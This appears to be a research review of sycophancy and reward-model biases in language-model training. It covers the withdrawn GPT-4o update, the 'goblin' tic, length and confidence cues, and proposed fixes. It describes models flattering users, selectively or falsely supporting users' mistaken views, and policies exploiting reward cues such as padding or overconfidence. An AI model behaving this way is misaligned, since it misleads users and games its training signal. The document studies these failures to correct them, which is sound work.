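Agreement can mislead people who treat it as evidence, even if they do not enjoy it. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 participants to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, with a chatbot supplying further examples. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Someone who guessed "numbers that rise by two" and then saw 8-10-12 would become surer of a wrong answer. Only 8.4 per cent of participants found the rule when the chatbot chose examples to fit their guesses, compared with 29.5 per cent when it showed random even numbers. With an unmodified GPT-5.1, 5.9 per cent found the rule, and participants' confidence rose about as much as with the chatbot that confirmed their guesses.

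Knowing that a chatbot tends to agree with them should help users, and a formal model estimates by how much. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models *delusional spiralling*, in which users become dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs during long conversations with a chatbot. A simulated user starts out 50 per cent sure of a false view and talks with a bot for 100 rounds. In each round, the user states an opinion, choosing the false view with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The bot then draws two facts, each with a 3/5 probability of supporting the truth. In an impartial reply, it reports one of them at random. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to make something up.

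A user who thinks the bot is impartial multiplies the odds of the false view by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5 after each report that supports it. Starting from 50 per cent, their belief rises to 60 per cent after one such report, and above 99 per cent once supporting reports outnumber opposing ones by twelve. Each increase makes the user more likely to voice the false view again, which prompts further support for it. If every reply is sycophantic, half of the simulated users become at least 99 per cent sure of the false view.

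Preventing the bot from inventing facts reduces the problem but does not end it. When the user voices the false view, there is a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one of the two facts supports it, so a bot that picks which facts to present can give true but misleading support that often. An impartial bot would do so 40 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the user knows that the bot always reports a supporting fact when it has one. The bot would have such a fact with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 if the voiced view were correct, and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 if it were wrong. A supporting report therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.84/0.64, or about 1.3, and raises belief in the view from 50 to 57 per cent. Even a fully informed user is right to be moved a little, because the selected fact is still some evidence.

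The informed users in the simulations knew that the bot might be sycophantic but had to infer how often. They spiralled much less than uninformed users, but when 10 to 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, they still spiralled more than they would have with an impartial bot. Above 50 per cent, they tended to notice the pattern and discount the replies. The pattern was harder to notice if the bot reported only true facts. But by Bayes' theorem, users who start out 50 per cent sure and correctly understand how the bot chooses its replies will become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood at most about 1 per cent of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible.

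A warning should therefore substantially protect people who treat agreement as evidence, provided they reason perfectly from it. The banners protected participants far less. Perhaps people do not apply a general warning to their own case, or perhaps agreement swayed them partly through something other than inference. The model cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations, because it assumes that users take no pleasure in being agreed with.

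### Flattery that people see through

Experiments on insincere praise give more direct evidence of liking. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave one of three kinds of feedback. Participants responded to the computer's flattery as positively as to praise they knew to be sincere.

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta later tested flattery with an obvious motive. According to their university, HKUST, 55 students received a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store. The students discounted the compliments on reflection, but their instant reactions to the store remained favourable. The American Marketing Association, which published the research, reports that these instant reactions had more influence than the considered ones. A rater who recognises flattery might still favour it, especially when working fast. The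 instant reaction could also be a hasty inference that the students later corrected, although this does not easily explain why the reaction survived the correction.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users who noticed flattery from ChatGPT stopped trusting its evaluations, which is what we would expect if they had taken its praise as evidence. Others who noticed it still valued the support.

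The available evidence suggests that more affirmation raises ratings only up to a point. If people simply enjoyed affirmation, stronger affirmation might act as a supernormal stimulus and earn still higher ratings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The version told to put accuracy before agreement scored lower than the version without special instructions, by 0.78 points out of 5 for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. But two versions told to be sycophantic scored no higher than the uninstructed one. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that perceived warmth was highest at the middle of five levels, where the reply supported the user but kept some balance.

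The uninstructed version was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 72 per cent of the time on one benchmark, compared with 55 per cent for the accuracy-first version. People may therefore want only a limited amount of affirmation, or they may mainly dislike being challenged. They may also have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone, which the researchers did not control for separately. In a different test, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with 82 per cent of its answers correct and the uninstructed version with 60 per cent.

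The liking explanation has more support here than it had for length or confidence, at least when a reply affirms the rater personally. Inference is still the better explanation for why raters prefer agreement with factual claims, particularly claims that someone else has made.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user feedback probably amplified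 the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. Shapira and colleagues' formula would predict such a shift for any reward that tends to be higher when answers agree with the user.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the company's pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

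The model was affirming the same users who gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, whereas the crowdworkers judged replies to other people's misconceptions. Paid raters who read strangers' conversations may therefore reward flattery less than users do, and giving more weight to users' approval may make a model more flattering.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could help if people come to distrust praise they enjoyed at first. But in Cheng and colleagues' study, participants whom the chatbot had affirmed were also more eager to use it again, so measuring satisfaction by how often users return could reward flattery too.

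## Creature metaphors, jargon and vagueness: preferences of the reward model

The users who gave the flattering GPT-4o a thumbs-up presumably enjoyed its replies. But a habit can also spread in a model's answers because the training reward favours it, whether or not any person does. From late 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward the company had designed for another purpose.

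### How the goblins spread

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The company noticed only because it was investigating complaints that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" a few times asked it to check for the word. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

A bigger increase came with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that mentions of creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting that told the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but accounted for 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

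An instruction to be playful explains some of this. To look for other causes, OpenAI compared training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The exact solution for RLHF adjusts the answers to each prompt using only the rewards for that prompt, so it would not predict this. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit rewarded in one setting can turn up in another. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained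 many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but its outputs mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4's. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

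The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* describes the reward as "meant to flag good answers", which suggests a general judgement of quality, but OpenAI describes it as a reward for one personality. OpenAI does not say how it built this reward or whether human ratings went into it. The case is good evidence that a reward can favour a feature its designers never intended, but it does not show whether any rater favoured goblins first.

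### Changing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and reward models' preferences on the same answers. It tested the effects of length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to increase one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both.

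Four reward models trained on the same preference data scored the pairs. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time, while people preferred it 33.7 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5 and 20.9 per cent. The reward models chose the vaguer answer about 61 per cent of the time and disagreed with people on more than half of those pairs.

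Reward models and people were much closer on the other features. Reward models chose the list version 89.5 per cent of the time, and people chose it about as often. People chose the answer that agreed more with the user about half the time, and reward models did so slightly less often. But similar overall rates do not mean that they chose the same answers. Reward models and people made different choices in 40.6 per cent of the pairs testing agreement with the user, not far below the 50 per cent expected if both chose at random, and in only 12.6 per cent of the pairs testing lists.

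The reward models showed almost no preference for or against jargon, while people disliked it. Training on such a reward would probably neither add nor remove much jargon. On length, the reward models favoured the longer answers and people favoured the shorter ones. GPT-4o was told to make each answer longer and change nothing else, so people's rejection of the longer versions counts against the idea that raters simply like long answers.

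The human percentages for length and for jargon each rest on about 90 usable pairs, so they could be off by 8 to 10 points. The agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that the three judges were unanimous on only about one in six of the length pairs, so three other judges might often have reached a different majority. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge. That comparison is the least independent because they already regarded a preference for vagueness as a flaw.

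People's apparent indifference to agreement should also be interpreted cautiously because they were not reading replies to their own opinions. The same was true of the crowdworkers who judged replies to misconceptions. Three chatbots used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the agreeable version roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, so replacing human raters with model judges could strengthen the preference for agreement as well as the one for length.

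### How a reward model learns to favour a feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers used a list, that answer was preferred 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4 per cent of the time, so jargon was a weak indicator of the preferred answer. This may be because people who know a subject tend to use its terms.

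The altered pairs broke that connection by adding jargon to an answer while leaving the rest much the same. People mostly rejected the version with more jargon. The reward models had learned from answers in which jargon came with other merits, and had apparently not learned that people dislike jargon on its own. This is the indicator explanation applied to a machine, because jargon was an informative cue in the training data and the reward models kept using it where it was uninformative. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

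A reward model could lead to a lot of lists even if it copied the training data faithfully. A 65.5 per cent preference for the answer with a list would correspond to a score gap of 0.64 points if the answers were otherwise equal. Strong optimisation (*k* = 5) would then make the answer with the list about 25 times as likely as the other, if both began equally likely.

A reward model can also pick up a preference from very few examples. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every comparison containing a list from a preference dataset, leaving about 71,600. A reward model trained on the rest preferred lists 51 per cent of the time in pairs that differed only in formatting. The researchers then added comparisons in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one. When these made up 0.14 per cent of the data, or about 100 comparisons, the preference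 for lists rose to 71.5 per cent. At 0.7 per cent of the data, the preference reached 77.5 per cent.

So few examples were probably enough because the two answers in each added pair were identical except for the list. The reward model could reduce its loss on these pairs only by scoring lists higher, and no other comparison in the data trained it to score them lower. Real ratings are messier, but a few raters who consistently prefer a feature could have a similar effect if that feature is otherwise rare.

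Attempts to correct one preference can produce the opposite one. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. An older model scored wordy answers higher. Several newer ones, trained on data that developers had curated to remove that preference, penalised wordiness so much that they more often chose a wrong answer over a correct but wordy one. All five scored a direct wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge. The developers' choice of data could have produced the preference against wordiness, even if no rater shared it.

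Zhang and colleagues also found that the reward model still chose the bold version 57.5 per cent of the time after they had removed every comparison containing bold type from their data. With 200 test pairs, that is only just distinguishable from chance, but it raises the possibility that a reward model has some preferences before it is trained on any ratings.

### Hidden preferences in artificial networks

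In a related debate among biologists in the 1990s, Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak proposed that *hidden preferences* are inherent in recognition systems, including animals' brains. A network that has learned to recognise one signal also responds in some way to every other signal, including new ones, and it may respond more strongly to some of them than to the signal it learned. In a 1994 simulation, Enquist and Arak evolved small networks to recognise a coloured pattern in different positions and orientations, while the pattern evolved to be easier to recognise. The patterns became symmetrical. They suggested that symmetrical markings in nature might likewise be a by-product of the need to recognise things from any angle.

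Dawkins and Guilford (1995), in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?*, criticised the use of very simple networks to explain ornaments and symmetry. Bullock and Cliff, in *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals*, repeated Enquist and Arak's simulation but rotated the patterns in steps of 22.5 degrees instead of 90. The patterns then evolved towards a single bright colour, and even those that began perfectly symmetrical lost their design. The underlying preference was for uniformity, and the original four orientations had made it look like a preference for symmetry.

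Whether a simple network resembles a brain matters less for reward models, because the reward model itself scores the outputs during training. Bullock and Cliff's finding applies more directly. A network's preferences depend on the examples it learned from, and researchers can mislabel those preferences. For example, a reward model that appears to respond to jargon might be responding to long words or a formal tone.

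Researchers can also search a reward model's preferences more easily than an animal's. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models trained for similar purposes ranked the tokens very differently. Some gave very low scores to words for identity groups, such as "blacks", which the researchers suspect is a side effect of training for harmlessness. If so, the words may have accompanied harmful answers in the training data, and the reward models may have extended the low scores to the words themselves.

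One developer used the same preference data to train two reward models, one based on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favoured "Freedom". In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between Gemma and Llama before any reward training. They then trained reward models from both on identical comparisons. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. In their other runs, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce the gap substantially.

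The raters' choices cannot explain that difference, because both reward models learned from the same ones. It is closer to a sensory bias, except that it comes from learning to predict text rather than from feeding. A reward model can therefore have both kinds of preference, some learned from the ratings as indicators and others carried over from its earlier training.

### Finding out whose preference it is

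When a reward model disagrees with the human choices in its training data, the disagreement does not show which side is biased. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found in *SEAL* that a reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons still scored the rejected answer higher in 26 per cent of them. Where the reward model disagreed with the human choice both before and after this training, a GPT-4 model's helpfulness and harmlessness labels agreed with the human choice only 34 per cent of the time. The two models may share a bias, but the raters may also have chosen carelessly or compared answers of similar quality. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to ambiguous comparisons.

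Altered pairs are more informative, because only one feature is supposed to differ and several people can judge each pair. The first step is to find which feature changes the score. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to suggest why a reward model had scored one answer above another. They tested each suggestion by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. At best, 48 per cent of the suggestions changed both scores in the expected direction, so a plausible explanation of a score is often wrong.

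Researchers can then show the altered pairs to people who have not seen the scores. If people share the preference, the raters are a likely source, and the known-quality and warning tests can help show whether they treat the feature as evidence of quality. If only the reward model scores answers with the feature higher, more careful rating of ordinary answers may not remove the preference, and the developer has to examine the training data and the base model.

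The people should resemble the original raters and work under similar conditions. Bharadwaj and colleagues required their paid judges to justify each choice in writing, which may have made them less tolerant of padding and jargon than someone rating quickly. The researchers also suggest that changing a single feature makes it stand out. People might therefore reject jargon in an altered pair, but in an ordinary pair overlook it or even take it as a sign of expertise.

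Comparing a single pair of answers would also be a poor way to test whether people really want creature metaphors. OpenAI writes that one "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming, and a rater might well choose the reply that has it. The habit became a nuisance through repetition, which a rater who sees one pair at a time can't notice. To find out, researchers would have to show the same person a long series of answers with and without the metaphors.

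## Which fix each explanation calls for

OpenAI dealt with the goblins partly by removing the reward that favoured them. That is a sensible fix for a cue unrelated to quality. But length, detail and a confident tone are often signs of quality, so removing the reward for them can make a model worse.

In world A, the invented world where cue and quality had a correlation of 0.5, choosing the answer with the most cue out of sixteen gained 0.88 standard deviations of quality. If a developer deletes the cue from the reward there, the ratings give no basis for choosing between answers, so the choice becomes random and that gain is lost. In world B, also invented, the cue is unrelated to quality, so deleting it does not reduce quality.

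Checking facts can also be the wrong fix. Suppose raters in world B learn the exact quality *q* of every answer but also like the cue, so they rate each answer *q* + 0.5*c*. The top-rated answer of sixteen then has 1.58 standard deviations more quality than average, close to the 1.77 it would have if raters didn't like the cue. But it also has 0.79 standard deviations more of the cue than average. A policy trained on these ratings gains as much from two units of cue as from one unit of quality, and padding is usually easier to learn than accuracy.

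*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases in which correcting for length did harm. When Singhal and colleagues balanced their WebGPT data so that raters' choices no longer favoured longer answers, the reward model's accuracy in predicting those choices fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent (guessing would give 50). Some loss is expected if the raters had favoured length by mistake, because the reward model no longer predicts the mistake. But Bu and colleagues, who used the same method in 2025, also trained a policy on the result. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before training, and a GPT-4o judge preferred them 25 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for answers from a policy trained the ordinary way. The judge may also have been biased towards length, so the extent of the harm is uncertain.

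### Giving raters better evidence

Raters who use a cue as evidence should rely on it less once they have better evidence. For the question about Mercury and Venus, a table of average distances beside the two answers would be enough. Poelitz and colleagues did something similar in their puzzle game, where precise descriptions and well-placed hedges more than halved the share of wrong choices that people accepted.

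Where no such check exists, developers can hire people who know the subject, but this has limits. In the study by Yang and colleagues, most of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. The lawyers also didn't agree much with one another. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others who had compared the same two quality levels on the same task 66.2 per cent of the time. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at about $48,500 for some 3,100 judgements, or roughly $16 per judgement, although many of the lawyers worked for free.

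The same lawyers did worse at identifying the better answer when they used a checklist, which is one possible way to stop experts from relying on length. When they scored answers against criteria that legal experts had written for each task, the better answer received the higher score only 54.2 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. When they chose between two answers, they picked the better one 66.9 per cent of the time. Scoring an answer also typically took 4.7 minutes, compared with 1.9 minutes for a choice. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so the criteria were probably too coarse to separate good answers from very good ones. These results may also understate the checklist's value, because the better answers were nearly always longer and lawyers could do well in the direct choice by picking the longer answer, which was harder to do when counting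 criteria.

### Rewarding the right amount of confidence

Developers can repair confidence as a cue by making a model sound sure only when it is likely to be right. The standard reward for questions with known answers is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model gains nothing under this reward by admitting doubt, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that the reward gives models an incentive to guess when they are uncertain.

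The alternative is to have the model state a probability with each answer and to grade that probability with a *proper scoring rule*. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) defines this as a rule under which a model does best, on average, by stating the true probability that it is right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the reward

$$R = v - (p - v)^2,$$

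where *v* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *p* is the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right. A model that states 0.6 receives 0.84 if it is right and −0.36 if it is wrong, an average of 0.36. A model that states 0.9 receives 0.99 or −0.81, an average of 0.27, and stating 0.3 also averages 0.27. For an answer whose true probability is *q*, the average reward is *q*² − (*p* − *q*)². The model therefore does best by stating *p* = *q* and by giving the answer most likely to be right.

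*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies two recently proposed rewards for confidence that lack this property. One penalises the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Without the smoothing, this penalty would push the model towards stating certainty. If the model has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the average gap is 0.48 when it states 0.6 and 0.40 when it states certainty.

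A proper rule can also favour deliberately wrong answers when developers add it to the reward for being right. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores −0.23 on average, even if the model honestly states 10 per cent. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would score higher, at 0. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* reports a proof that such training favours both accuracy and calibration only for a particular class of proper rules.

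These rewards need an answer key, so they don't directly cover advice or explanations. They also grade confidence given as a number, whereas readers mostly respond to words such as "certainly". Yeh and colleagues' method changes the words instead. It estimates how sure an answer sounds, corrects that estimate using how often such answers have been right, looks up phrases that convey the corrected level, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. If answers that sound 90 per cent sure are right 65 per cent of the time, the rewritten ones should sound about 65 per cent sure. Calibration improved by up to 58 per cent, but language models judged how sure the text sounded, so human readers might find that it matches the answers' accuracy less well.

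### Collecting new ratings

When raters judge the current policy's outputs, they can respond if a cue stops being informative, and a reward model fitted to their ratings would reflect the change. As a rough indication of the possible effect, a reward model fitted to the Freelancer.com employers' choices in 2024 would have given 42 per cent less reward for a standard deviation of tailoring than one fitted to their choices before ChatGPT.

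That estimate may be too optimistic for raters, who have less reason than employers to notice that a cue has lost its value. If raters like the cue, they will reward it again in a new batch of ratings, so new ratings work best when raters also receive information about quality.

### Hiding or equalising a cue that distorts

When a rater's impression is distorted, the fix is a check that does not depend on that impression, such as running a program or comparing a quotation with its source. Warnings are a poor substitute, as the earlier table of three raters shows.

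The developer can also hide the cue from the rater, as Nisbett and Wilson did when they showed the Belgian lecturer without sound. For model outputs, the developer could rewrite both answers in the same tone and layout before anyone rates them. Rewriting may also change the content, as may have happened when Yang and colleagues lengthened the weaker legal answers.

Their simple model of that experiment also predicts that if the two answers were equally long, the lawyers would choose the excellent one 57.0 per cent of the time instead of 70.3. Only the 7.0-point advantage from everything else would remain. Losing the other 13.3 points would not matter if the lawyers had merely been swayed by bulk, but if length had been a useful sign of how complete an answer was, they would be choosing worse.

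*Length-controlled evaluation* adjusts for length statistically after the judgements have been collected. The best-known version is used in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares a new model's answers with those of a reference model. Analysts fit a regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote each answer, the difficulty of the prompt and the difference in length between the two answers. They then use the regression to predict the win rate at a length difference of zero. Suppose a model wins 64 per cent of comparisons, which is 0.58 in log-odds, and the length term accounts for 0.40 of that. The remaining 0.18 corresponds to a win rate of about 54 per cent.

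According to Lamparth and colleagues, leaderboard gains from wordiness shrink substantially under such controls, with both model judges and human voters. But the correction is incomplete. In a 2025 study they cite, researchers changed only the length they asked a model to write, and its length-controlled win rate still varied between 23 and 29 per cent. Length control also changes only the evaluation, so a policy trained on an uncorrected reward will still write long answers. The regression may also subtract credit for useful content that made an answer longer.

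Pairs with deliberately mismatched cues can reveal how much a reward model depends on style. On the benchmark RM-Bench, the top-ranked reward model chose the better answer 89.0 per cent of the time when length and formatting favoured it, 74.7 per cent when the two answers matched in style, and 46.6 per cent when length and formatting favoured the worse answer. Its average of 70.1 per cent does not show that it did worse than chance in the last case.

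### Editing the reward model

If raters simply like a cue, informing them will not help, so the developer has to act on the reward. The method of Fein and colleagues edits a finished reward model without retraining it. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers and calculates the score from that list. To find the part that represents wordiness, the researchers took correct answers to school mathematics problems, with an average of 171 words, and had a language model expand them to an average of 477. They averaged the lists for the long versions, subtracted the average for the short ones and treated the difference as a direction, **p**. The edit then removes an answer's position along that direction:

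$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{edited}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

Here **h** is the list of numbers for one answer and α is the strength of the edit. If an answer lies 3 units along the direction and the reward model adds half a point per unit, the full edit (α = 1) lowers its score by 1.5 points and a half-strength edit lowers it by 0.75.

The edit worked well for length. In an older reward model that favoured long answers, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 on a benchmark unrelated to the mathematics problems. In a newer model that had learned to penalise wordiness, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, as expected if the edit was undoing an overcorrection. Average accuracy across the five reward models fell only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. When each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics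 problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

The reward models' handling of confidence was harder to fix. Fein and colleagues attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to answers and tested whether each reward model preferred higher confidence on the questions it could answer correctly. The table gives the resulting correlation for two of the models.

| Strength of the edit | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B |
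|---|---|---|
| None | 0.182 | 0.350 |
| Half | 0.328 | 0.353 |
| Full | 0.386 | 0.129 |
| One and a half | 0.008 | −0.005 |

The full edit doubled the correlation in one reward model and removed most of it in the Llama-based one. Before the edit, the Llama-based model's preference for confidence already depended more than the other model's on whether it could identify the correct answer, so deleting the preference also deleted information. This is the difference between world B and world A, and it appeared in two reward models that one developer built with the same training pipeline.

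The edit did not work for agreement with the user. On questions that the reward models could otherwise answer correctly, they favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24 to 63 per cent of the time. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses, apparently because the direction that represented agreement also represented something useful.

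### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues avoid that problem by penalising agreement only when the user's view is false. They ask which policy stays closest to the one ordinary training would produce while agreeing with false views no more often than the starting model did. The answer is to train as usual but subtract a fixed amount from the score of each agreeing answer. With *k* for optimisation pressure, as before, that amount is

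$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where *m*₁ is the average of *e*^(*kr*) among the starting model's agreeing answers and *m*₀ is the same average among its other answers. Suppose half the agreeing answers score 2 and half score 0, while every correction scores 1. The average scores are equal, but training would still increase agreement because of the answers that score 2. The penalty needed to prevent this is 0.43 points at *k* = 1 and 0.66 at *k* = 2. If ordinary training would not increase agreement, the penalty is zero.

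This fix is designed only to stop training from making sycophancy worse, so it leaves any sycophancy the starting model already had. It requires a detector that can recognise both agreement and false views. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement is often implicit, and that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so they suggest a single average penalty.

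They have not trained a model with the penalty. The nearest test is a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of sycophancy from a reward model's scores. They used the scores to choose the best of up to 32 answers. As the number of answers grew, the chosen feedback on poems became more sycophantic under the original scores but less sycophantic under the adjusted ones. With a second reward model, sycophancy already fell as the number grew, and the subtraction made it fall further. Lamparth and colleagues point out that nobody measured whether the chosen feedback was otherwise good.

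### Changing whose judgement counts

Developers can also change the raters instead of the reward. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models will favour agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person holds the mistaken belief. A different rater may not share that belief, and the answer would not flatter them.

Nobody has tested this directly, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of preference datasets offers suggestive support. Independent raters also know less about what the user needed, so a developer might use them to judge flattery and keep users' own ratings for usefulness. Language models are a poor substitute for independent people here, because the chatbots that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges favoured agreement more than people did.

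### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Removing one cue can also make another grow, which Lamparth and colleagues call *reward bias substitution*. They demonstrated it by training a small Llama model on general prompts with a standard reward model, minus a penalty for length:

$$\tilde{R} = R_{\text{model}} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}.$$

They trained four policies at each of three penalty levels, 0, 4 and 8 points per hundred tokens. They then tested the policies on new material, including TriviaQA, which has factual questions that require a written answer, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test. For TriviaQA, they had each policy output the probability that its answer was right.

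| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The stronger penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 0.56 to 0.41, and confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these problems and judged the penalty a success. Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty was responsible.

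Lamparth and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to the length penalty. Models often write more when they are unsure because they hedge and qualify, so shortening their answers removes hedges. Reward models also tend to score confident answers higher, so the policy can recover some of the lost reward by sounding sure.

The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 0.19, and 0.15 of that came from the fall in accuracy. The penalty may therefore have mainly damaged the model's ability to answer, and raised its confidence only slightly. The researchers did not measure whether the reward depended more on confidence after the change, or whether the policies refused more questions. Accuracy also varied a good deal among the four policies trained with the strongest penalty (95 per cent interval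 0.29 to 0.52). The experiment used one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts.

Agreement did not change significantly in this experiment, but it has been linked to shorter replies elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's actions were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and posts. Telling people that they are right takes fewer words than explaining why they are wrong, so a penalty on length could favour flattery.

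### Why a fixed set of answers cannot reveal substitution

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on answers collected beforehand, checking that scores no longer correlate with length and that the model still picks the better answer. The policy then produces different answers, in which the cues may be related differently.

A simplified version of the argument by Lamparth and colleagues shows how this happens. Suppose a reward model adds half a point for each standard deviation of length and the same for confidence, and both cues follow a bell curve. Training then moves the average of each cue by *k* times its covariance with the reward. If long answers in the starting model tend to be hedged, with a correlation of −0.8 between length and confidence, then at *k* = 1 confidence rises by 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1 standard deviations. If the developer removes the reward for length, which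 was holding confidence down, confidence rises by 0.5 standard deviations instead.

If length and confidence are instead unrelated in the starting model, confidence rises by 0.5 with or without the correction, so nothing has shifted from one cue to the other. The reward model and the correction are the same in both cases, so any test on the same fixed answers must give the same result. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can distinguish a successful correction from substitution, or from a correction that lowers quality, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set. Adding more answers does not help, because the missing information is about the policy.

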